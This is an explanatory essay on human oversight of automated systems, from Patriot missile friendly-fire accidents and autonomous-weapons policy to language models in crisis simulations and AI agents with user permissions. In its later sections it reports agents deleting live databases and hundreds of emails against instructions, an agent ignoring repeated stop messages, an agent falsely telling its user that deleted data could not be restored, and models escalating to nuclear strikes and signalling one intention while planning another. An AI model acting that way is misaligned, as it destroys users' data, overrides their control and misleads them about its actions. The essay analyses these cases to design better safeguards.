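The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash, but here a person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) included the operators at Three Mile Island.

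In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The following year a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash.

The NTSB, which does not assign legal blame, named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

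Elish's term only partly fits the outcome, because Vasquez had more control than it implies. She could have watched the road, and she broke both a company rule and her basic duty as a driver. But it was Uber that decided, months in advance and without time pressure, to switch off Volvo's automatic braking, delay its own system's braking by a second and remove her colleague from the car. Only Vasquez, who had a few seconds to act, was criminally convicted.

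Some newer laws shift responsibility to companies. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government plans to bring fully into force in 2027, will protect the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for the way an authorised car drives itself. That person will still have to take over when the car signals them to and gives them enough time. The protection would not have covered Vasquez, because it applies only to cars that can drive safely without a person watching them.

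## Automated air defence and unintended escalation

Regulators can require a car to give its driver ten seconds' notice, but armed forces can't control how much warning they get of an incoming missile. They have therefore long used air-defence weapons that can pick a target and fire by themselves. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot missile system, whose computer followed fixed rules and used no AI, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three crew members of the two friendly aircraft.

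### The Tornado and the F/A-18

Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator has to authorise each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, writes in *Patriot Wars* that the Army took the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot watches much lower and busier skies, where it can easily mistake one object for another.

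The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait at 2:48 a.m. on 23 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British board of inquiry, a symbol on a nearby Patriot crew's screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. The battery sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, at a range of 25 kilometres according to FlightGlobal.

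The board found that the Tornado's answering device had a fault, probably a loss of power that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery lacked the codes for a second kind of query. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile was also very broad, because programmers had based it on missiles worldwide rather than on those Iraq was known to have.

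The crew could have refused to fire, but they had almost no grounds for refusing. The missing reply seemed to confirm the symbol on the screen, but the computer had already used it as one of the criteria for choosing that symbol. Waiting would have helped more. The board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but the Army trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

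After this accident, commanders wanted targets checked again before any shot. Hawley reports that they put the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only that they should prepare. Because the system was in automatic mode, the first ready launcher fired at once. The interceptor's seeker searched for the nonexistent missile and found an F/A-18 returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The Register (2004) named the pilot who was killed as Nathan White.

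An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair. The officer either had not known that the batteries were in automatic mode or had forgotten under pressure, and Hawley doubted that the crew ever knew they had fired at an aircraft. The standby order had put a person back in the loop, but he did not know which of his words would fire the weapon.

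A missile symbol was also less reliable than it looked because nearly everything in the sky over Iraq was friendly. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles during a period with about 41,000 coalition flights. The batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft by mistake. That is about 0.005 per cent of the flights, but 18 per cent of the 11 targets the batteries engaged. Under such conditions, even a very accurate system can be wrong about a large share of its targets.

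A general who asked for Hawley's help described the crews' work as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by "one minute of panic". Hawley had warned of such accidents in an unpublished paper in 1992, after Patriot's apparent success in the first Gulf War made the Army confident in the automatic mode. The Army then cut crews' training and used less experienced operators. It made some improvements after 2003, including training crews to question the system's classifications, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

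### What waiting can cost

According to the Defense Science Board, the same batteries engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened defended areas, and none of these missiles caused damage or deaths. After the second shootdown, the Air Force prohibited Patriot crews from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. No more missiles came after this order, but Hawley says that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for asking permission to be practical.

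Ships face the same problem. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The ship had a rapid-fire gun that could have engaged the missiles automatically, but the crew had not expected an attack and had left it on standby. A gun set to automatic can also fire on neutral aircraft nearby.

A radar 20 metres above the sea can detect a missile flying at 5 metres from about 28 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, the missile arrives in just over 90 seconds, and one three times as fast takes about 30. If a person needs ten seconds to approve each shot and 12 missiles arrive together, approval alone takes two minutes, so even a good operator would make the last decisions after the missiles had arrived.

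Hawley therefore supports a high level of automation against mass attacks, and warns that operators who trust it too little can also lose the battle. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control, but it also expected future crews to face missiles and aircraft at the same time. A rule that works when most aircraft are friendly may be fatal in a mass attack, and a crew may have to recognise within seconds that the situation has changed.

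Rivalry also encourages militaries to remove human approval. Suppose two navies can each fire in five seconds automatically, or in 15 with human approval. If one drops the approval step, it can fire ten seconds before the other, which then has a reason to drop it too, even if both would be safer keeping it. On 30 September 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth made speed part of the case for a new Autonomous Warfare Command. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The command is meant to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to a Pentagon memo described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

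### Directive 3000.09

The main US policy on such weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The revised version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot, so a commander who switches on an automatic weapon for an hour in a certain area may have exercised enough judgement. If the weapon cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or prompt its operator for further instructions.

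Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before it is developed, and three must approve it again before it is fielded. The directive makes an exception for supervised weapons that defend staffed bases or crewed vehicles and ships against attacks that leave little time to respond or overwhelm the defence with numbers. These weapons may select only objects as targets, not people, and they still need testing, training and clear controls. The exception fits Patriot's job well, but it also lets weapons of the type involved in the 2003 accidents avoid the highest level of review.

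Another clause addresses the mistake behind the loss of the F/A-18 by requiring controls to show clearly which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take by itself. If the battalion officer had seen a warning that a ready launcher would fire immediately, he might have given a different order.

Hawley is sceptical of such general requirements. An older rule of "positive human control" had applied to air-defence systems for about 20 years, and in his experience it often meant little more than having somebody at the console. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a more recent survey, covering military AI projects in general, by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The office questioned ten officials working on ten projects, and three did not know whether anyone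 would continuously monitor their project once it was in use. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten is a small sample from more than 300 projects.

As of March 2026, the Pentagon had last updated the directive in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. A week later, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a hasty revision, including shorter testing and less room for human judgement. His office published his questions, which included how the new directive would prevent friendly fire. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending that summer. The deadline was 3 September, so the 2023 terms may change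 or may already have changed.

### The flash war argument

Paul Scharre, who worked on the original directive at the Pentagon, later warned in *Army of None* (2018) of a "flash war". He feared that the automated forces of two rivals could react to each other, as trading programs did in the Flash Crash of 2010, and fight a battle before either government understood what had started it. Some of the claims his argument depends on are stronger than others.

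It first assumes that both sides have weapons that fire without approval. Scharre counted at least 30 countries with automatic defences of this kind. Automatic weapons for attack are less common, though armies are working on them. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the US Army, in a memo of 1 October 2026, called for faster delivery of "autonomous fires", meaning artillery or missiles, by the 2028 financial year. A person might still have to approve the targets of such a weapon.

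The opposing weapons must also set one another off. If each automatic attack leads to *r* further automatic attacks, the total is

*1 + r + r² + r³ + …*

With *r* at 0.5, the fighting dies out after about two attacks. With *r* at 1.5, the tenth round of replies contains about 58 attacks and, at five seconds a round, comes in under a minute. Real fighting would slow down as the weapons ran out of ammunition or targets within reach, but it could destroy a fleet before then.

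For defences that only shoot down missiles, *r* should be close to zero, because a missile cannot return fire. It rises if both sides' automated systems are also allowed to attack the ship or launcher that a missile came from. Automating only the defence against incoming weapons therefore carries much less risk of a flash war than automating retaliation as well.

A small version of this interaction happened in Iraq between forces on the same side. The Defense Science Board records that a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that seemed to be an enemy system. The battery's radar had apparently locked on to the aircraft, and the pilot's warning equipment flagged this as a threat. A human pilot decided to fire, but if the aircraft had been an automatic drone and the battery had responded automatically, the two could have started fighting without any enemy involved.

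Scharre's most convincing point is that nobody can halt both sides in a military conflict. Exchanges paused trading and cancelled some trades in the 2010 flash crash, but no equivalent body can pause fighting between two navies or undo its results. A government can apologise and pay compensation for a mistake, but it cannot reverse the deaths. If one side switches off its own weapons while the other keeps firing, it may lose its ships.

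The weakest claim about unintended escalation is that a fast clash would become a war. Bringing up more troops, ships and aircraft takes hours or days, and leaders decide whether to send them. In January 2020, a few hours after Iran had fired missiles at American troops in Iraq, an Iranian air-defence crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran and killed 176 people. An Iranian commander said the operator had ten seconds to decide and could not reach his superiors. Iran denied responsibility and then admitted it, and no war with the United States followed.

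Leaders can also escalate after a false alarm even when they have time to check it. On 4 August 1964, American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin reported an attack by North Vietnamese boats that almost certainly never happened. The commander at the scene soon warned that bad weather and overeager sonar operators might explain many of the reports. The United States still bombed North Vietnam the next day. If automated weapons had actually sunk a ship, leaders would have faced even more pressure to respond, and would have had to work out from damaged or secret software who had fired first.

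The argument is therefore strongest for forces that are already close together in a crisis, and for attacks on computer networks, where a program can respond in milliseconds and does not run out of ammunition. The 2023 directive does not apply to cyber weapons.

### Stanislav Petrov's doubt

*Army of None* opens with a Soviet false alarm in 1983. Just after midnight on 26 September, a new satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who was on duty at the warning centre, had to report to his superiors and told them it was a false alarm, although he later said he had thought the chances of a real attack were about even. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had probably misled the satellites.

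Petrov thought an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He also knew that the system was new and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Missiles from the United States would have taken nearly half an hour to arrive, so he had minutes to decide. He could also use a second set of sensors and some general knowledge about war that nobody had put into the satellite's computer, whereas the Patriot crew in Kuwait had one minute and no independent evidence.

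It is uncertain how close the world came to war that night. Petrov could not launch anything, and if he had reported an attack, his superiors might also have waited for the radar. His story is famous because the alarm was false. If the missiles had been real, his government would have lost several of its remaining minutes to the same doubt. One correct guess at even odds does not show that people generally judge better than machines.

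People have also misread situations that a computer recorded correctly. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The captain decided to fire a little under four minutes after first regarding the aircraft as a threat, which was more time than the Patriot crew had. The crew also had better data than Petrov, because the ship's Aegis computer correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing. But crew members, who were fighting Iranian boats at the same time, reported that it was descending towards them.

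*Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) uses the Vincennes and the Patriot accidents as evidence that the way armed forces buy and develop software contributes to accidents. Hawley similarly complained that the Pentagon fixes detailed requirements early and learns too little from users afterwards. The Navy overhauled its training for Aegis crews. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, in AIhub's *Robust human organizations* (2019), concluded from Scharre's account of the overhaul that nobody should deploy AI where the people around it cannot work to very high standards of reliability.

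Petrov's case supports delay and independent evidence more than it supports human instinct. A designer could program a warning system to wait until both satellites and radar had detected an attack before reporting it. But somebody has to think of that rule beforehand, and on that night only Petrov had thought of it.

### Language models in crisis games

Researchers have begun to test how AI models behave in simulated crises. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, describes games in which eight copies of a language model each ran an imaginary country. Over 14 turns, each copy chose from 27 kinds of action, from opening talks to a full nuclear attack. Some games began peacefully, and others began with an invasion or a cyberattack.

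All five models that Rivera's team tested escalated in some games, sometimes suddenly. They tended to build up their arms but rarely used nuclear weapons. The most violent was a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not trained to follow instructions or avoid harm. The reason it generated for one nuclear attack was that it had the weapons and should use them. Its behaviour is weak evidence about the models that companies sell, but the other four escalated too.

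For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used a tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapon in about 95 per cent of the games, though all-out nuclear attacks were rare. The models reasoned about what their opponents believed and sometimes signalled one intention while planning another, and none chose to give in, even when it was losing.

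GPT-5.2 was cautious in games without a fixed end and lost all of them. In games with a known final turn, it escalated sharply and won most of the time. Testing it only without a deadline would have made it seem restrained.

A crisis game leaves out most of what restrains a government. The models had no citizens to lose, no allies to consult and no generals who might refuse an order. They may have treated the game as a story or a contest, where players are expected to use the weapons on the menu. Payne also built accidents into his simulation, so an action could go further than the player intended. A different menu or wording might have produced fewer nuclear strikes, and 21 games are too few to show how much these choices affected the results.

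Max Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts play out a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then asked language models to simulate the same teams. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts' but could be more aggressive, and they changed more with the details of the scenario than the experts' did. The experts were also playing a game, so they may show more or less restraint in a real crisis.

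These games are more relevant to leaders asking AI models for advice than to the flash war argument. They do not test that argument, because the players take turns and play does not continue until each has moved. If the models advising both sides treat concessions as unacceptable, leaders may escalate even with hours to think. Nobody has shown how far real leaders would follow such advice, and no government is known to have given a language model authority over nuclear weapons.

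### Twenty seconds for each target

Software can also propose targets and leave the decision to a person. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli *+972 Magazine* on a system called Lavender, which used machine learning to rate how likely people in Gaza were to belong to armed groups. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects early in the war. Some said they had spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving an attack, mostly to check that the target was a man. They believed the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

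The Israeli military denied this account. It said that it did not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one, and described the system as a database for comparing intelligence sources. It also said that analysts had to examine each target independently and check that an attack complied with international law. Abraham's sources remain anonymous, and outsiders cannot inspect the software or the records of its use. The dispute is partly about what officers did in practice, and a rule requiring these checks does not show whether officers carried them out.

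If the officers' account is accurate, the military often had time for longer reviews. The Patriot crew had only a minute because an incoming missile limits the time to respond. According to Abraham, the military often waited for suspects to return home and then bombed the house, so in many cases it had hours or days to check. One officer spending 20 seconds on each of 37,000 names would finish in about 206 hours. At an hour per name, the work would take 37,000 hours, or about 18 officers working full-time for a year. The military could have made time for longer reviews by assigning more people or approving fewer targets.

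A 20-second check also cannot correct the errors that matter most. A reviewer may notice that a name belongs to a woman, but is unlikely to discover that a man has inherited a militant's old phone. At an error rate of 10 per cent, a list of 37,000 people would include about 3,700 whom the system had wrongly marked. Automation bias makes reviewers more likely to miss such errors.

CSIS, a research institute in Washington, argues that policy should treat software that selects targets as part of the weapon, even if a person or a separate drone carries out the attack. Weapons rules would then cover more of this software, but they would also need to limit how many targets one person may approve in an hour. Otherwise a commander could have a person approve targets so quickly that the decisions were almost automatic.

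### Promises, hotlines and a treaty

The narrowest proposed limit concerns nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use them. The statement created no inspections or penalties. It also covered only the decision, while Petrov's problem arose earlier, in the system that warned of an attack. A president with ten minutes to decide may fully control the launch order and still rely on an automated warning that nobody has time to check. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France had made a broader promise to keep people involved in every action critical to informing or carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons.

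The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline between their capitals in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis harder to manage. A hotline is too slow to interrupt a 30-second clash, but it can let leaders explain an accident before either side sends reinforcements, which is when a flash war would most likely grow. This only works if the other side answers, and China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after US forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

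In 2021 Scharre and the political scientist Michael Horowitz suggested that rivals agree beforehand on how autonomous ships and aircraft should behave near one another, much as the American and Soviet navies did for their crews in 1972. Rivals might also keep such weapons out of certain areas. Greater distance gives people more time to respond, as it does for air traffic controllers.

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict and those designed to attack people. The treaty would restrict other autonomous weapons by type of target, area, duration and number of attacks, and require that people be able to step in. A cap on attacks would limit a runaway exchange of fire, but it would not have saved either aircraft in 2003, because the first engagement was the mistake in both cases.

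Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under a UN convention on conventional weapons since 2014. They asked a group of experts to work out the elements of a possible agreement before the convention's review conference in November 2026. Decisions under the convention require consensus, so one country can block a text that nearly all the others support. In November 2025, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 156 to 5 for a resolution calling for progress on the issue. The United States and Russia voted against it.

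Any treaty would also be hard to enforce. Inspectors can count missiles, but a Patriot launcher looks the same in automatic and semi-automatic mode, and its crew can change modes with a switch.

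## AI agents that act with a person's permission

Like a Patriot crew, the user of an AI agent can choose between approving each action and letting the system act alone. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the user can switch between the two with a keyboard shortcut. These agents run on language models, so the cases here involve AI in the full sense, unlike most of the earlier ones. In each case, the user had given the agent access to email, files or databases, and the agent did harm by using that access.

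### The loop, the prompt and the stop command

Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* uses a common short definition of an agent as a language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. The model itself only produces text, and an ordinary program around it turns some of that text into actions. If a user asks an agent to tidy an inbox, the loop runs as follows:

1. The program sends the model the request and a list of tools, such as one that searches email and one that moves messages to the bin.
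2. The model produces a tool call, a line of text in a fixed format, for example a search for messages older than a month.
3. The program checks whether this call needs approval. If it does, the program shows the user a prompt and waits.
4. The program runs the call and adds the result to the conversation.
5. The program sends the whole conversation back to the model, and the steps repeat from the second until the model replies without a tool call.

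The permission prompt comes at the third step and puts the user in the loop for that call. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the product originally asked by default before every file change and operating system command. Users who find this tiresome can approve whole classes of action in advance, which leaves them on the loop.

If the program running an AI agent handles a stop command itself, no further tool calls run. If the program instead adds the command to the conversation as an ordinary message, what happens next depends on the model's response. The message may also have to wait until the current call has finished. Neither kind of stop can recall a request that another company's computer has already carried out.

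Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code works for a median of about 45 seconds before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell slightly. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026, found that each human prompt led to around ten actions on average and sometimes more than 100. Ten actions in 45 seconds would be one every four or five seconds. A person can watch actions at that pace but can't check many of them.

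### Replit: a freeze that existed only in words

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded the software community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from Replit. On the ninth day the agent deleted the live database. Fortune (2025) reported that this wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing was to change. Huang (2026) adds in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* that Lemkin had written important limits in capital letters.

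But the freeze was only text in a conversation. The program did not block changes during the freeze, and an agent meant for development work could write to the live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it "should never be possible", according to SFist (2025). He announced that Replit would separate development databases from live ones. The agent's excessive permissions were decisive. A slower agent with the same access could have done the same damage, since Lemkin was not approving its calls one by one.

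The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin tried Replit's rollback feature anyway and got the data back. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described this feature. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups and rollbacks, so it could not direct users to the right remedy.

Screenshots also showed the agent describing its own "panic" and "catastrophic failure of judgment". These statements are weak evidence of what went wrong, because the agent wrote them afterwards in response to questions, just as it wrote the false statement about the rollback.

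### OpenClaw: four messages that did not stop it

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, gave the open-source agent OpenClaw access to her real inbox after testing it for weeks on a small practice one. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to (Willison, 2026).

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a conversation grows too long, OpenClaw replaces the older part with a summary, a process called compaction. Yue's real inbox was large enough to trigger it, and the summary left out her instruction to wait. The agent began moving messages to the bin and the archive.

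Yue noticed while it was happening. Her screenshots show that she asked what was going on at 6:00 p.m., then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent carried on. It was running on a Mac mini elsewhere in her home, so she ran to the computer and shut down every process on it. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the agent had by then binned or archived hundreds of emails. She could probably restore most of them, because archived messages are easy to find and email services usually keep binned ones for a few weeks.

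A reply to Yue's post, quoted by PC Gamer, claimed that the single word "stop" would have worked. She had used the word twice, but never alone. The release notes for a version that followed within days support this explanation. OpenClaw (2026) added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases that halt the agent, but the phrase still has to be the entire message, and the notes do not list "Stop don't do anything".

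Such strict matching prevents needless halts. "Stop the newsletter from reaching my inbox" is a normal request, and a program that halted at every "stop" would interrupt a lot of useful work. But when an agent has access to someone's email, a needless halt usually wastes a few seconds, while a missed command to halt can lead to the loss of hundreds of messages. A large button that always works would avoid having to choose between these risks, because users wouldn't have to guess which words halt the agent.

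The timing condition explains most of this case. Yue detected the fault, understood it and decided what to do within about two minutes, but her stop command had no effect, and that failure determined how much the agent deleted. The agent could delete email because it had more permissions than it needed. Its task was only to suggest deletions, which requires permission to read email but not to delete it.

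### PocketOS: nine seconds and one command

Jer Crane runs PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use for bookings and payments. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, he describes how an agent deleted his company's live database on Friday 24 April 2026. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.

The agent was doing a routine task in a test copy of the system when a login detail did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database. To do that it needed a token, a string of characters that works like a password between programs, and it found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletions across his whole account with Railway, the company that hosted his data. The agent sent one command, which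 deleted the volume containing the live database in nine seconds.

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. On Saturday, customers arrived at rental companies that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway stored its ordinary backups in the same volume as the data, so they seemed to be gone too, and the newest other copy was three months old. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane still did not know whether Railway could recover anything.

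Railway recovered the data from separate backups that it keeps for disasters. In the company's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote that the customer was running again with everything restored. Leib (2026) reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Crane confirmed this.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether users could restrict what a token gave access to. Crane wrote that they could not, while Abdelwahab said that Railway offered narrower tokens but that its website did not make the choice obvious. The narrower tokens he lists mainly limit where a token works, for example to one project. Crane also wanted limits on what a token can do, since someone changing the web address of a live service doesn't need a token that can delete the service's database.

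Speed mattered more here than in the Replit case, because nobody can interrupt a single command that takes nine seconds. But a slower agent would have sent the same command, and Crane would still have learned of it afterwards. The decisive facts were that the token allowed the deletion and that it took effect at once. Railway already gave customers 48 hours to undo such a deletion if they made it through the website, but not through the API.

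Cursor's agent also worked under written rules against destructive actions the user had not requested. Like Lemkin's freeze and Yue's instruction to wait, these rules were text for the model to follow. Crane concluded that such rules are only advice, and that the systems an agent connects to must enforce the real limits.

### How much approval catches

A permission prompt is an enforced limit because the program waits for an answer, but the person may answer carelessly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click without reading.

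The figure alone does not show that, because most prompts concern harmless commands. If one in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent of all prompts. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a programming task with the agent. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

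The decline fits what is known about automation bias. People at work may do better than the overall rate suggests, since the testers were not risking their own files. Anthropic also used the result to justify a new product setting. But even if people caught three times as many dangerous commands in their own projects, they would still miss more than half.

Many users stop seeing permission prompts at all. By Anthropic's count, a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. Among users of the command-line version, 43 per cent have told it to allow any command that starts a certain programming language, such as Python. This permission allows almost anything, though it looks narrow, because a Python program can delete files, send data or start other programs.

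In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and in over 40 per cent by their 750th session. Interruptions also rose, from 5 to around 9 per cent of turns, over a similar range of experience. Anthropic reads this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed.

That may be true, but most of the interruptions were not emergencies. The most common reason (32 per cent) was to give the agent missing information or correct it. Another 17 per cent came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who interrupt for such reasons are clearly following the work. It is unknown how many harmful actions they stop, and following the work would not have helped anyone stop a deletion that took nine seconds.

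People examine some requests more closely than others. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval, but only 3 per cent of single actions. Some of these rejections may reflect a preference for another design rather than caution. But plans also arrive less often and concern something the user cares about. However, a plan covers only what the agent expects to do, so a plan for the routine task at PocketOS would probably not have mentioned deleting the database.

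### One reviewer and fifty agents

Approval becomes harder when one person is responsible for many agents. An engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when he needs to. Suppose a company runs 50 agents, each making 20 tool calls an hour, and sends one call in ten to a reviewer:

*50 × 20 ÷ 10 = 100 reviews an hour, or 36 seconds each.*

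If a company's AI agents request approval for a command every 36 seconds, a single reviewer has time to read a short command, but often not to find out which database it would affect. If a proper check takes two minutes, the company needs at least four reviewers.

Even a reviewer who keeps up on average will fall behind at times, because requests do not arrive evenly. If requests arrive at random, one every 36 seconds on average, and each review takes exactly 30 seconds, queueing theory gives an average wait of 75 seconds before a review begins. If each review takes 35 seconds instead, the average wait grows to about ten minutes. The agents stand idle while they wait, so a reviewer who takes five more seconds to think will soon feel pressure to speed up.

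The calculation is also based on slow agents. An agent that makes a call every 4.5 seconds makes 800 an hour, and 50 such agents make 40,000. A single reviewer checking a tenth of those calls would have 0.9 seconds for each.

How the company selects calls for review is as important as how many it selects. If it picks one in ten at random, nine out of ten dangerous calls never reach the reviewer. If the reviewer then refuses 13.6 per cent of the dangerous calls that do, review stops between 1 and 2 per cent of all dangerous calls. At 100 reviews an hour, the reviewer reaches the 50th call in half an hour, and Anthropic's testers caught only one in twenty dangerous calls after their 50th.

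### Letting agents act within limits

The alternative is to decide beforehand what an agent may do without asking, as trading firms do with limits on orders and positions. Actions that people can easily undo run freely. Those that they cannot undo wait for a person, take effect after a delay or are simply unavailable. For an office agent, a company might set limits like these:

| Action | Can people undo it? | Limit |
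|---|---|---|
| Edit a document | Yes, from an earlier version | None |
| Move email to the bin | Yes, until the bin is emptied | 50 messages a day |
| Delete a database | While a copy exists | Takes effect after 48 hours |
| Pay a supplier | Rarely | $500 a day in total |
| Write to customers | No | Saved as a draft for a person to send |
| Delete backups | No | Unavailable |

This could greatly reduce the reviewer's work. Anthropic's autonomy study estimated that 0.8 per cent of nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents were irreversible. If that share applied to the 1,000 calls an hour in the example above, a person would need to review only eight and would have seven and a half minutes for each. The estimate is uncertain, because one of Anthropic's own models classified each call separately, without information about what happened afterwards. But even if the true share were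 four times as high, the reviewer would have almost two minutes per call.

Railway adopted a limit of this kind after the PocketOS incident. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that deletions ordered by a program could now be undone for 48 hours, as deletions made on the website already could. Abdelwahab summed up the principle as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". Crane needed ten minutes to raise the alarm. Under the new rule, the agent's command would still have interrupted his service, but he could have recovered the data by undoing the deletion.

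The rule covers only whole volumes. An agent with access to the database itself could delete every record one by one, and the data could then be recovered only from a backup. For this reason, Crane argued that backups must not share a volume with the data they protect. The agent should also have no token that gives access to the backups.

Crane also wanted confirmation steps, such as typing the name of a volume before deleting it. This is a good check on an absent-minded person, but an agent can type the name too. Confirmation by email is no better if the agent can read the inbox. The approval has to come through a channel the agent cannot use, such as a prompt on the owner's phone.

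Spending caps limit the loss when an agent repeats an error. If an agent gets stuck overnight and buys $2 of computing a minute, it spends $1,200 in ten hours. A $200 cap would stop it after 100 minutes. Fifty agents with separate $200 caps could still spend $10,000, so a company that runs them also needs a cap on their combined spending.

Caps can limit messages in the same way. The Daily Star, citing Bloomberg, reports that software engineer Chris Boyd's OpenClaw agent sent more than 500 unwanted messages to random contacts. Nobody could unsend all of them, but a cap of ten new recipients a day would have limited the embarrassment.

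Some actions are both urgent and hard to undo. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes five criteria for how much freedom to give AI in software security: how serious the consequences are, whether people can reverse the action, how urgent it is, whether people can verify the result, and whether an attacker could exploit it. An agent that detects a break-in cannot wait two days for permission, but it can often act quickly in a reversible way, for example by locking an account instead of deleting it.

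### Harmless steps that add up

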